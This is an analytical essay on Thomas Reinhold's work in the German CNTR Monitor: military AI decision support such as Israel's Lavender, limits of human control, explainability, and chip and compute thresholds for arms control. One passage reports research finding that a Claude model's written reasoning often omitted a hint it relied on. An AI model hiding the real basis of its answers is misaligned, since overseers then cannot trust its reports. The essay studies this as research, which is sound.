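# Thomas Reinhold and the CNTR Monitor on military AI, cyber capabilities and arms control

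## Reinhold's role in the CNTR cluster and its annual Monitor

Thomas Reinhold is a computer scientist and peace researcher who works on arms control for cyberspace and artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023 he joined the Cluster for Natural and Technical Science Arms Control Research (CNTR), a German research network that studies how new technology affects war and how states might limit the dangers. The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) runs the cluster with the Technical University of Darmstadt and the Justus Liebig University of Giessen. Its main product is the CNTR Monitor, a free annual report on technology and arms control. For the first edition, in 2024, Reinhold wrote the chapter on AI, semiconductors and the military, and co-wrote a study of twelve countries' security strategies with three others.

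### The cluster

PRIF's Cluster for Natural and Technical Science Arms Control Research (CNTR) began in January 2023, less than a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and presents that war as its impetus. Drones, precise air defences and cyber operations had shown how much technology can shift the balance on a battlefield, even where the most advanced weapons played only a small part. CNTR brings together political scientists, biologists, chemists, physicists, engineers and computer scientists, in line with the German Council of Science and Humanities' 2019 recommendations for peace research. The Council is an advisory body on research policy. Political scientists can judge which governments might accept a limit on a weapon, but determining whether inspectors could verify that limit often requires knowledge of physics or software.

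The German Federal Foreign Office funds CNTR's work. PRIF first gave the funding period as four years, ending in December 2026, but its press release for the second Monitor gives it as 2023 to 2027 (PRIF, 2025). A foreign ministry is a natural sponsor for this kind of advice, though the arrangement is somewhat circular. *Technologien, die Erkenntnisse für die Sicherheitspolitik liefern* (2026), PRIF's announcement of the third Monitor, recommends that Germany back new verification technologies in negotiations and direct research funding towards them, which is close to what the ministry already pays CNTR to study.

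Reinhold's research group studies "emerging disruptive technologies", which could overturn existing power relations and let a weaker military overtake a stronger one. These range from hypersonic missiles, which some armed forces already have, to military quantum computers, which may be decades away, with cyber operations and military AI in between. Christian Reuter, a computer scientist at Darmstadt, and Niklas Schörnig, a political scientist at PRIF, lead the group. PRIF considers the traditional arms control method of setting numerical ceilings difficult or virtually impossible to apply to any of these technologies. Governments can agree on a number of missile launchers and count them, but software can be copied so easily that a count of copies would mean very little.

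### Reinhold's path

Reinhold studied computer science and psychology in Chemnitz, according to *Dr. Thomas Reinhold (PostDoc)*, a page of the Darmstadt chair for Science and Technology for Peace and Security (PEASEC). PRIF's staff page, *Dr Thomas Reinhold*, lists him as a non-resident fellow from 2010 to 2018 at the IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, where he worked on the militarisation of cyberspace. Between 2015 and 2017 he was also an advocate in this field, leading the "Cyberpeace" campaign of a German association of computer scientists for peace and social responsibility.

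He began his doctorate at PEASEC under Reuter in 2018 and completed it in 2023. His dissertation, *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace*, starts from the observation that many established arms control measures fail in cyberspace for technical reasons, and that even the concept of a weapon is unclear there. Reinhold borrowed tools from other parts of computer science and built three prototypes. One classifies cyber weapons by features that a technician can measure. Another would let rival states jointly reduce their stockpiles of software vulnerabilities. The third would let a state suspected of a cyberattack plausibly show that it had not taken part. Usually the task is to prove who did, which is very hard. In the abstract, Reinhold remarks that engineers are not much used to deliberately restricting a technology's capabilities.

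His work on AI also predates the Monitor. In 2022 he and Schörnig edited *Armament, Arms Control and Artificial Intelligence*, a collection on machine learning in the military. He later wrote with Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan and Alexander Blanchard on the technical, legal and ethical sides of military AI for a compendium from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. SIPRI had first prepared the texts as briefs for seminars with the European Union and its member states.

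Reinhold's current position is less certain than his past ones. The PRIF staff page dates from 2024. PEASEC's page on him is now headed "Former Research Associate (2018-2024)", but its text still describes him as a postdoctoral researcher in CNTR. His Darmstadt post probably ended while his Frankfurt one continued. SIPRI's biography *Dr Thomas Reinhold*, online in November 2025, describes him as a researcher at the cluster, and PRIF listed him among the Monitor's authors that same month. The only evidence for 2026 is a book chapter on civil society and critical infrastructure that PEASEC tags as CNTR work, and book chapters often appear long after they are written.

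### The Monitor and its authors

In CNTR's *Editorial* (2024), the Monitor's editors, Malte Göttsche and Christopher Daase, set it two tasks: to assess the security risks of particular technologies and the prospects for regulating them, and to identify technical work that could improve security, for example by making agreements easier to monitor. The 2024 edition has a focus chapter on the year's theme, five "trends" that each briefly survey a single technology, two longer "analyses", and an annex on treaties and international AI initiatives. It also includes recommendations for policymakers. In the German edition, Reinhold's AI chapter takes up six pages and the strategy comparison twenty. Two outside scholars, Jürgen Altmann and Kathryn Nixdorff, reviewed earlier versions of the trend and analysis chapters.

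| Edition | Theme | Appeared | Reinhold's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Perspectives on Dual Use | 21 November 2024 | Sole author of "Artificial Intelligence, Semiconductors, and the Military"; co-author of "A Global Perspective on New Military Technologies in National Security Strategies" |
| 2025 | New Realities of AI in Global Security | 6 November 2025 | One of 16 listed authors; chapter or chapters unclear |
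| 2026 | Verification in an Era of Rapid Technological Change | November 2026 | Unclear |

CNTR's *Perspectives on Dual Use* (2024) lists Reinhold alone for the AI chapter in its table of contents, and Abdullah Kasim Korkusuz, Reinhold, Schörnig and Liska Suckau for the comparison of strategies. Those four names are in alphabetical order, so the order doesn't show who wrote which part, and a claim from the comparison belongs to all four. There is no separate chapter on cyber weapons, although that is Reinhold's main field. The table of contents names no one for the focus chapter on dual use, so that chapter is best read as the Monitor's position and not as his.

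Chapters in the 2025 edition are harder to attribute because PRIF lists the 16 authors together, without saying who wrote which chapter. The title closest to Reinhold's 2024 subject, "Navigating AI in a Geopolitical Innovation Race", is not his. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of think tanks, lists it under Stefka Schmid, Carlo Diehl and Reuter, while PEASEC's *CNTR Monitor 2025* credits only Reuter and Schmid. The edition also contains a new comparison of different states' technology preferences. The four people who wrote the 2024 comparison are all among the 16 and may have written this one too, but this is a guess.

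### Arms control, verification and dual use

Arms control covers more than disarmament. In *Arms Control and its Applicability to Cyberspace*, a 2024 textbook chapter whose abstract PEASEC reproduces, Reinhold and Reuter explain that arms control aims to prevent conflict and stabilize relations between states by making the use of a weapon less likely or by regulating that use. States can cap the number of weapons, reduce it to zero or ban a type outright. To verify compliance, the parties observe, count or monitor particular activities.

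Few treaties with formal verification arrangements remain in force, according to CNTR's *Virtual Book Launch* (2026), so the 2026 Monitor covers verification "with and without treaties". The possible tools it discusses include commercial satellite images, AI that sorts and evaluates inspection data, quantum sensors for measurements that used to be costly or barely feasible, and methods for tracing genetically modified material to its origin. PRIF says developers must first make each of these reliable, trustworthy and fit for use in an inspection.

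Dual use makes much of this difficult. In the focus chapter of the first edition, CNTR's *Perspektiven auf Dual Use* (2024) gives the term two meanings. In the classical sense, a good is dual-use if it serves both a legitimate civilian purpose and a military one, perhaps after some adaptation. Goods here include software and basic technologies as well as objects. This definition would cover much of what any economy makes, so regulators usually look only for goods that are a major or key element in building up military capability. The wider sense, which comes from the life sciences, covers well-meant research that has no military application as such but that someone could misuse for an illegal weapons programme, a crime or an act of terrorism.

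On either meaning, a regulator can't decide whether to restrict an object by looking at the object alone. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. A treaty that only listed forbidden substances would have to either ban chlorine, which no industrial country would accept, or allow it. CNTR concludes that a regulator also has to judge what the holder intends to do with the object, which lawyers call a subjective element.

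The definitions in the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons include this element, through what lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose that the treaty does not prohibit. The ban in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 likewise depends on whether agents and their means of delivery serve hostile purposes or armed conflict. In CNTR's view, the two treaties could become comprehensive only because of this criterion. A substance that was unknown when the treaties were signed falls under the ban as soon as someone makes it to poison people.

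The drawback is uncertainty over who decides whether a purpose is permitted. Intentions are harder to establish than chemical formulas, so domestic law gives some authority the power to rule on them. Internationally, such an authority is mostly missing. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the chemical ban, has only a limited say in how states interpret the criterion, and no organisation oversees the biological ban. The UN Security Council tried to take over both rule-making and decisions with Resolution 1540 in 2004, with limited success. Each state therefore largely applies the jointly agreed criterion for itself. CNTR sees adding objective criteria that narrow the room for interpretation without narrowing the ban as the most promising remedy, though a difficult one. The chemical treaty already has one such criterion, which allows toxic chemicals only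 in types and quantities that fit the permitted purpose.

It is doubtful that much of this applies to AI. The general purpose criterion works only if some purpose is forbidden, as with nerve gas. Most military uses of software and chips are lawful, so an army's intent to use a processor for war does not make the processor illicit. For conventional weapons and the goods that go into them, governments have instead relied on export controls. They coordinate these through non-binding arrangements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members keep a common list of sensitive goods and technologies. Each government still decides what to sell and to whom, and according to CNTR, loyalty to allies has often mattered more than arms control.

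Members update such lists by removing what has become obsolete and adding what now looks militarily useful. Computer processors that were restricted under Cold War rules are harmless today, while the United States and others try to keep the newest chipmaking technology from China and Russia. During the Cold War, advanced technology very often began in military programmes and spread to civilian life. Since the 1990s, it has tended to move the other way, especially in computing and telecommunications, so a government that wants to control a weapon at its source may find that the source is an ordinary company.

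### What the 2025 editors left aside

The editors, now joined by the CNTR biosecurity researcher Kadri Reis, chose AI as the theme of the second edition. Göttsche said in PRIF's press release that bleak visions of fully automated war often dominate the debate, and that the Monitor would instead look at technologies already in use or about to be. The edition therefore covers AI that finds and selects targets or helps to plan missions, AI that helps chemists and biologists discover molecules and can even run experiments by itself, the use of AI in verification, and competition for the resources needed to make chips.

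There is a good case for this restriction, because systems in use leave evidence and a ministry can act on advice about software it is buying now. But agreements take years to negotiate, and a rule that diplomats draft for the systems of 2025 may take effect when systems are quite different. The restriction also leaves out the possibility that much more capable systems escape their operators' control, and with it the question of whether states should stop some lines of development before anyone deploys the results. The Monitor had come closer to that question a year earlier. In the 2024 focus chapter, CNTR argued that technologies with grave effects on security might need new institutions, and cited a call by leading AI researchers for an international organisation to supervise AI development.

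## Military AI and the limits of human control

The first half of Reinhold's chapter for the 2024 Monitor, *Artificial Intelligence, Semiconductors, and the Military*, compares how Ukraine and Israel, both at war, adopted AI. In Ukraine, applications were developed in response to the situation. Soldiers and developers integrated them into military processes as they went along, then tested and extended them in the field. Israel had prepared for longer, with a strategy for building AI into its military decision-making and the technical and logistical structures to support it.

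Reinhold finds that AI mainly serves as decision support in both wars. The software gathers data from many sources, filters and ranks it, and passes the result to people who plan operations. In Ukraine, such systems predict troop movements. Israel's best-known systems help to find targets. Lavender deals with people, and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) deals with buildings and other objects. Armed forces want decision support because their sensors produce more data than their staff can read. They also want to shorten the "sensor-to-shooter" time between detecting a target and firing a weapon. For example, a US research project called Convergence aims to cut this time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, according to Reinhold's part of *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, the compendium for the EU (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025).

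The contrast between the two countries holds up well for the software. A statement on both systems by Israel's army, the IDF (2024), dates the Gospel's first operational use to 2021. The contrast is weaker for the rules on using the software. In *Lavender*, by the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024), intelligence officers say that early in the Gaza war the army gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. If they are right, Israel loosened the rules within weeks, although it had planned the technology for years.

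Decision support has since spread. The US Department of Defense wants it "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", according to Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. US forces also used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, in the operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

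### Autonomous weapons and cheap drones

SIPRI gives the common definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human intervention. Reinhold sees AI as suited to such weapons because it can handle unfamiliar terrain and noisy data, and can learn skills such as aerial combat in a fighter jet without anyone writing down the rules. Engineers can also link several AI systems, so that one processes radar data, another identifies targets, a third steers, and a fourth combines their outputs.

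Every modern smartphone has chips that can analyse images, and the same capability now fits into a small quadcopter, which makes large numbers of such drones affordable. The United States envisages swarms of autonomous drones under its "Replicator" programme, and NATO members have discussed something similar for their borders with Russia.

Reinhold (2026) updates the Ukrainian case in *Artificial intelligence, semiconductors, and the new geopolitics of security*. Ukraine has fitted commercial drones with AI, Russia is experimenting with AI in its Shahed attack drones, and improvements that used to take years now take weeks. Part of the motive is electronic warfare. An operator can't approve a strike over a jammed radio link, so a drone that can complete the strike alone has an advantage. Reinhold concludes that events are outpacing the debate about keeping a "human in the loop". He says he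 works partly from contractors' demonstrations, white papers and technical specifications, which are better evidence of what companies offer than of what works reliably at the front.

### The argument from micro-decisions

Most of the debate about human control concerns weapons that fire by themselves. Reinhold's more interesting claim is that the problem begins earlier, with software that only advises. He doesn't set the argument out formally, but it runs roughly as follows:

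1. Before a human sees anything, the system has filtered and analysed the data, making countless "micro-decisions" about what matters.
2. Nobody explicitly defined these micro-decisions in training, and the operator can't see them when the time comes to decide.
3. Armed forces adopt the system for its speed, so they increasingly come to see human intervention as a bottleneck.
4. A human's final say therefore does not by itself secure human control.

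In nuclear early warning, AI that filters data can influence a launch decision even when no machine can launch a weapon. Governments have little time to respond to a suspected attack, so military planners are interested in AI that detects signs of one in images and sensor data. Reinhold warns of "escalation by mistake" even where AI "only" filters and analyses. A president with minutes to respond to an apparent attack would be relying on information that the software helped to produce. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also doubts that human control over the launch decision would be enough, citing automation bias, the tendency of people who work with a machine to rely on it too much and stop checking it.

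The claim about bottlenecks has support from inside the Israeli military. In 2021 an officer published a book under a pen name, arguing for a machine that could generate thousands of potential targets during a war. The officer complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Abraham identified the officer as the man who commanded Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, in 2024.

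### Lavender as a test case

Reinhold cites Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call but leaves out its figures, which show what the argument could mean in practice. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male. The officers said the army knew that the system made errors in about 10 percent of cases.

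At 20 seconds each, one person could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the error rate held across the list, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The check would have caught few of these errors, because a man with no link to any armed group would pass it just as a Hamas commander would.

The international law researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak explained the scoring in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org. Israel holds phone locations, payments, video footage, messages and information on family ties in Gaza. The system starts from a few confirmed militants and measures how closely everyone else's data resemble theirs, a method called positive-unlabelled learning. It turns this into a score from 1 to 100. People then set a threshold, and everyone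 who scores above it becomes a target.

The micro-decisions here would be how much a payment, a phone contact or a cousin adds to someone's score. No officer chose those weights, and an officer who sees only a name and a number can't inspect them. But Woodcock and Rehak know about the data from journalists' investigations, so their account explains Abraham's more than it confirms it.

The IDF disputes most of this. In a reply to the Guardian, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one, and called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF says that a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and a commander decides whether to strike after an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm. It also says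 that neither Lavender nor the Gospel may be the sole basis for a target.

The IDF and the unnamed officers contradict each other on whether Lavender predicts who is a militant, and the officers' testimony is hard for outsiders to check. Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify the claims. The two accounts disagree about human review less than they appear to, because the IDF mostly describes its rules, while the officers describe what they did. A duty to examine each target independently does not specify how long the examination must last, and the IDF gives no figures for time spent or for errors. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a comparison of the two accounts on the legal blog Opinio Juris, observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

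Reinhold's point about filtering holds even if the IDF is right about everything. According to the IDF, the Gospel suggests which objects an analyst should research, and both tools are meant to direct analysts to information that is likely to be relevant. Even a careful analyst may therefore never see a record that would have cleared someone, if the software ranked it too low.

### Where else control might lie

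Human staffs filter information too. A commander who reads a two-page briefing relies on dozens of officers who decided what to leave out, and can't see those judgments either. Generals have had control despite this, so hidden filtering alone isn't enough to destroy it.

Software differs from a human staff, though. A commander can ask an officer why they discarded a report, and can discipline them if the answer is bad. Different officers also make different mistakes, some of which colleagues will catch, whereas a single model applied to a whole population repeats the same mistake wherever the same pattern occurs. But engineers can test software in ways that nobody can test a staff, by running it again on the same data, changing one input, or measuring its errors on cases where the answer is known. An army could have good control over a system whose individual outputs nobody can explain if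 it had tested the system well and used it only in conditions like those of the test. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly argues that effective deployment depends on understanding what these systems can and cannot do.

For Lavender, such testing would have been difficult. Woodcock and Rehak describe a system that learns from confirmed militants and many unknown people, with no set of confirmed civilians. Nobody can calculate an error rate from such data alone, so someone has to investigate a sample by hand. War also provides little feedback, because a strike often destroys the evidence of who the target was. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, accepts that machine learning could in theory make analysts more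 accurate, but finds no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model in use.

The rules of use probably mattered at least as much as the model. Officers told the Guardian that before October 2023 several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign it off, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. After the Hamas attack of 7 October, their superiors shouted at them for more targets. The same software would have led to fewer strikes under the old rules, and the people who set the threshold and relaxed the review were exercising control. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues more generally that the danger comes mainly from how people use and over-rely on AI, and much less from the technology itself.

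I think this goes a little too far, because the software changes which rules are workable.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, repeats an Israeli press account that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, 48 hours into the war, why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November it had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014 and at roughly three times the daily rate. Ben Daniel's essay is fierce advocacy, but it makes a point that Reinhold's argument lacks. The laws of war apply to each attack separately, so even checking every target carefully does not limit the total number of attacks.

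Reinhold's modest conclusion, that a human's final say is not enough, therefore holds. It does not show that decision support makes human control impossible, since commanders can still choose the threshold, the tests and the time allowed for review. Küsters, in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, a paper from the Centre for European Policy, takes the stronger view that time pressure, automation bias, opacity and inexperience make human control an illusion. But an army can address at least the time pressure and inexperience.

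### Can the machine explain itself?

Reinhold is pessimistic about using explainable AI, a family of methods for tracing why a model produced a given output, to show operators the micro-decisions they can't otherwise see. He argues that these methods fall far short of the explanations humans can give, and that they reduce the performance and speed for which armed forces want AI. He therefore considers armed forces unlikely to adopt them without binding legal requirements.

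Reinhold repeats the first two claims in similar words in his part of the compendium, but neither text measures the loss of performance. The chapter cites a 2020 survey of the field. Work on language models from 2025 supports the claim about human explanations and complicates the one about performance. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic described a method for following some of the steps inside Claude. Even on short prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand the result. This kind of tracing does not make the model's answers worse, but it takes too long for an officer with 20 seconds, though an investigator may have time for it after a strike.

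Reading the model's own written reasoning is quicker but unreliable. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Humans also invent reasons after the fact, so Reinhold's comparison is too generous to people.

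To decide whether a man belongs to Hamas, an analyst needs evidence about the man and may not need to understand the network. Software can point to the intercept or photograph behind a suggestion without revealing how it weighed them. The IDF says its analysts check the Gospel's suggestions against the underlying sources. If so, a basic kind of traceability has spread without a binding law on AI, contrary to Reinhold's prediction. But the officers Abraham interviewed said that nobody required them to look at the raw intelligence behind Lavender's choices. A law requiring developers to supply explanations would achieve little unless it also required officers to read them.

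Voluntary commitments have not gone much further. NATO's members included explainability and traceability in the principles for military AI they adopted in 2021. Alexander Blanchard, who wrote the ethics part of the compendium section, finds very little practical guidance on applying such principles. Existing guidance consists largely of questions for staff to work through, which can shift the burden from institutions to individuals who may lack the expertise.

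### Rules for advice and rules for weapons

Reinhold had already written about regulation in a PRIF blog post of 7 May 2024, whose German title translates as "The military use of artificial intelligence needs rules: but there is no agreement on which ones". In the chapter, he recommends that the debate build on long-familiar questions about autonomous weapons, such as human control, responsibility, international law and stability between adversaries.

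In the legal part of the compendium section, Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan explains why the duty to review new weapons is harder to apply to software that advises. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges the states that have joined it to review whether new weapons are legal. This duty almost certainly covers systems that find and attack targets by themselves, but lawyers disagree about decision support. Some would include it where it forms an integral part of military decision-making, others only where a state has chosen to extend its reviews that far. The duty to take constant care to spare civilians applies either way, and can cover how data is gathered and handled. Hoffberger-Pippan also thinks one could argue for a ban on autonomous weapons that keep learning in use, because their behaviour may change after the review.

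The 2025 Monitor gives decision support a more prominent place. In its summary, PEASEC lists the growing use of AI in military planning and strategic state behaviour as the first of three main themes, and warns that AI can destabilise by speeding up battlefield operations. Reinhold raised a similar concern a year earlier, but it is unclear whether he wrote any of the 2025 material on planning. SIPRI dates a similar change among diplomats to 2023, when talks that had mostly concerned autonomous weapons expanded to targeting, planning and intelligence analysis. Diplomats still have to agree on what counts as military. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that some countries' armed forces also do policing and border control.

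The formal talks in Geneva, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, remain focused on autonomous weapons. The convention's members first convened experts on the subject in 2014. On 21 November 2026, governments there agreed to start developing international rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, but the decision leaves open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

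If the drafters keep the definition limited to weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, the rules will not cover a system like Lavender, because a person approves each strike. Extending the rules to require human approval would help little, since a 20-second check that the target is male would satisfy them. To meet Reinhold's objection, the drafters would have to specify what evidence the approving officer must see, how much time the officer has, and who is responsible for the threshold that put the name on the list.

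## Chips, computing power and the means of verification

A rule on how long an officer must study a target is hard to check from outside because the evidence is in a headquarters that no foreign inspector will enter, whereas large computers are easier to find. At the end of his 2024 chapter for CNTR, Reinhold argues that although AI is digital, powerful AI depends on specialised servers and network equipment, so "there may still be opportunities for arms control". He adds that other countries would have to take up the idea and develop it.

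This partly solves the problem that counting programs is meaningless when they can be copied. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, but training a large one takes a lot of electricity and expensive chips that few companies can make. In his chapter of the 2022 collection, Reinhold had already searched for control points along an AI system's life cycle, from development to use. For the largest models, training is the obvious control point because it uses thousands of chips for weeks, while a finished model can run on much less equipment, almost anywhere.

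In his 2026 article in the journal TATuP, Reinhold calls chips a technology with "measurable and quantifiable parameters" and notes that fierce competition makes their progress relatively public. The article is about technology assessment, the study of how new technologies affect society. He recommends that assessors watch chips closely, which is a weaker proposal than a treaty.

### Checking the hardware figures

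The chapter's electricity figures are consistent with each other. In the German edition, CNTR (2024) gives about 1,500 watts for one unit of Nvidia's GB200 generation, which combines an AI chip with supporting hardware, and 100 megawatts or more for data centres with tens or hundreds of thousands of units. At 1,500 watts each, about 67,000 units would use 100 megawatts, leaving none for cooling.

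The English web edition omits a multiplication sign and gives the speed as "4510¹²" operations per second. The German edition has "45*10¹² Billionen", which multiplies by a trillion twice, because a German *Billion* is a trillion. Reinhold almost certainly means 45 × 10¹², or 45 trillion. That is only about 32 times the 1.4 trillion he gives for an iPhone 14, which would hardly justify the expense.

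The likely explanation is numerical precision. Forty-five trillion matches the rate Nvidia gave at launch for calculations with 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations often need. AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and at 16 bits the same chip can reach about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, more than fifty times as many. A treaty limiting operations would have to specify their precision.

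### What 10²⁶ operations would look like

Suppose that a chip achieves 10¹⁵ operations per second in practice, well below its theoretical maximum, and that a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, a number that appears in several laws. As illustrative arithmetic:

- 10²⁶ operations ÷ 10¹⁵ operations per second = 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 1.16 million chip-days
- 1.16 million chip-days ÷ 10,000 chips = about 116 days

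At 1,500 watts per chip, the 10,000 chips would draw 15 megawatts and use about 42 gigawatt-hours over the whole run, not counting cooling. With 100,000 chips, the run would take less than 12 days but draw 150 megawatts.

Satellites show large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Customs records can reveal deliveries of chips, and utility records can reveal unusual electricity use. Inside, an inspector could count the chips and check their serial numbers. *War on the Rocks*, an online magazine on security policy, calls the monitoring of training compute "moderately transparent" for this reason.

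It is much harder to establish what the chips are calculating. The same hall could be training a model to find targets, forecasting the weather or answering customers' questions. Electricity use gives only a rough idea of how many operations the chips have performed, and doesn't show their purpose. A 15-megawatt hall would also stand out much less than the 100-megawatt sites in Reinhold's chapter, and a developer could split the work between several halls, though this would slow it down. To rule out such splitting, an inspector would need records of what ran on each chip and some assurance that nobody had falsified them.

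### Executive Order 14110 and the thresholds in law

Reinhold cites Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, as evidence that governments can regulate AI by measuring it. According to the chapter, the order made total computing power the basis for US export controls on devices and finished AI products. The German text makes the same claim, so it did not originate in the translation.

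The order's thresholds in fact triggered reporting requirements. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the US government about the training, how it protected the finished model, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³ operations. Anyone with a computer cluster theoretically capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and capacity.

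Under separate export rules, the Commerce Department had restricted chip exports based on the chips' performance since October 2022. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have extended the controls to some models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply.

Reinhold's error makes his example look worse than it is. Arms control usually begins with declarations, in which each party states what it has so that others can check. The order's reporting duty was much closer to such declarations than to export controls, which let one government deny a technology to another. But the reports went only to Washington, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

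Other laws still use compute thresholds. The last column shows how long the illustrative cluster of 10,000 chips would take to reach each threshold.

| Rule | Training threshold | Main consequence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked in 2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Reports to the federal government | 116 days |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ operations | Presumption of "systemic risk", with extra duties to test the model and reduce risks | 12 days |
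| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency duties; large developers must also publish safety frameworks | 116 days |

None of these rules limits what an army may build, and the EU's act excludes AI that serves only military, defence or national security purposes. The rules show that lawmakers can define a threshold and that companies can count the computing power they use. That is useful, but it falls well short of a precedent for arms control between rivals.

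The figure used for chip speed also matters. At 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, a cluster would have needed about 40,000 chips to reach the order's hardware threshold. The 10,000-chip hall would have stayed below it, so the government would have learned of the training run only from the developer's own report.

A more serious objection is that more efficient training may let developers build very capable models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In the TATuP article, Reinhold recalls that the Chinese company DeepSeek announced its R1 model in early 2025 and claimed competitive performance at much lower hardware costs. Nvidia's share price fell by 17 to 18 percent in a day because investors feared weaker demand for its chips. Reinhold adds that the technical success behind such models remains debated. If the savings are real, a treaty with a 10²⁶ threshold could miss models that its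 drafters would want to cover. They could set a lower threshold, but it would cover more civilian models and would have to keep falling as training methods improved.

Outsiders also struggle to tell how much computing power a model took. For ChatGPT 5, the TATuP article gives only an estimate of 200,000 chips for training. Inspectors might do better to monitor a laboratory's total capacity, which supports its experiments as well as its final training runs.

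Even that would not help with many weapons. No limit on data centres would stop cheap drones that analyse images with smartphone-grade chips. A system that scores people by their phone records probably also needs far less computing power than a large language model.

*Risiken und Chancen neuer Technologien (2026)*, a chapter of the Friedensgutachten, the annual report of German peace research institutes, is accordingly more pessimistic. According to the chapter, export controls and arms control work only to a limited extent because AI is mostly software, easy to transfer and often openly available. Governments would have to control abstract functions instead of products, which is hardly practical. Reinhold is one of eleven authors, so it is hard to tell whether he has changed his mind or accepted a colleague's wording. The hardware argument is best read as applying only to the largest models,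 which makes the two texts compatible.

### Chip controls and the rivalry with China

Chip production is concentrated in a few companies and countries, which makes chips countable but also makes them a source of power. In the TATuP article, Reinhold describes a supply chain in which American companies such as Nvidia design the chips and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures many of the most advanced ones. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns, and it depends on optics from Zeiss in Germany. China dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, which are used in semiconductors and sensors. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips, design software and manufacturing equipment to China. It has also pressed ASML to limit maintenance on machines that Chinese customers already own.

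Reinhold's 2024 chapter warns that this contest may increase international tension, especially over Taiwan. It says the United States tries to protect the island through "kill switches" that could destroy chipmaking equipment. The Bloomberg report it cites is headlined "ASML and TSMC can disable EUV machines", which suggests the companies control the switches.

Taiwan relies on what Reinhold calls the "Silicon Shield": an attack would disrupt the world's chip supply, which should deter attackers. Export controls may weaken this protection. If China cannot buy Taiwan's best chips, it has less to lose if a war destroys the factories. Reinhold doesn't take the argument this far, but it shows one way his general worry could come true. It is unclear how much weight the argument deserves, since China still buys many less advanced chips and would suffer from the wider economic crisis.

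Rivalry also makes it hard to agree on a limit for chips, because neither side has much reason to accept the formula the other prefers. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million. A freeze would preserve a threefold American lead, while an equal ceiling at China's level would force the United States to give up about two-thirds of its chips. Limits on single clusters might be easier to negotiate than national totals, and perhaps more useful, because CSIS regards China's ability to concentrate enough chips as more decisive than the overall count.

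Governments have also used chip controls for ordinary bargaining. In June 2025 China agreed to license exports of rare earths, and the United States agreed to lift new controls and allow licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, according to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, also from CSIS. By late September the United States had expanded its restrictions again. SIPRI fears that controls aimed at particular countries will damage the multilateral export control regimes, which use agreed lists that apply regardless of destination and are based on shared security reasons. A government that has seen its rival trade chip restrictions for minerals will probably doubt that the next proposal to count chips is about safety.

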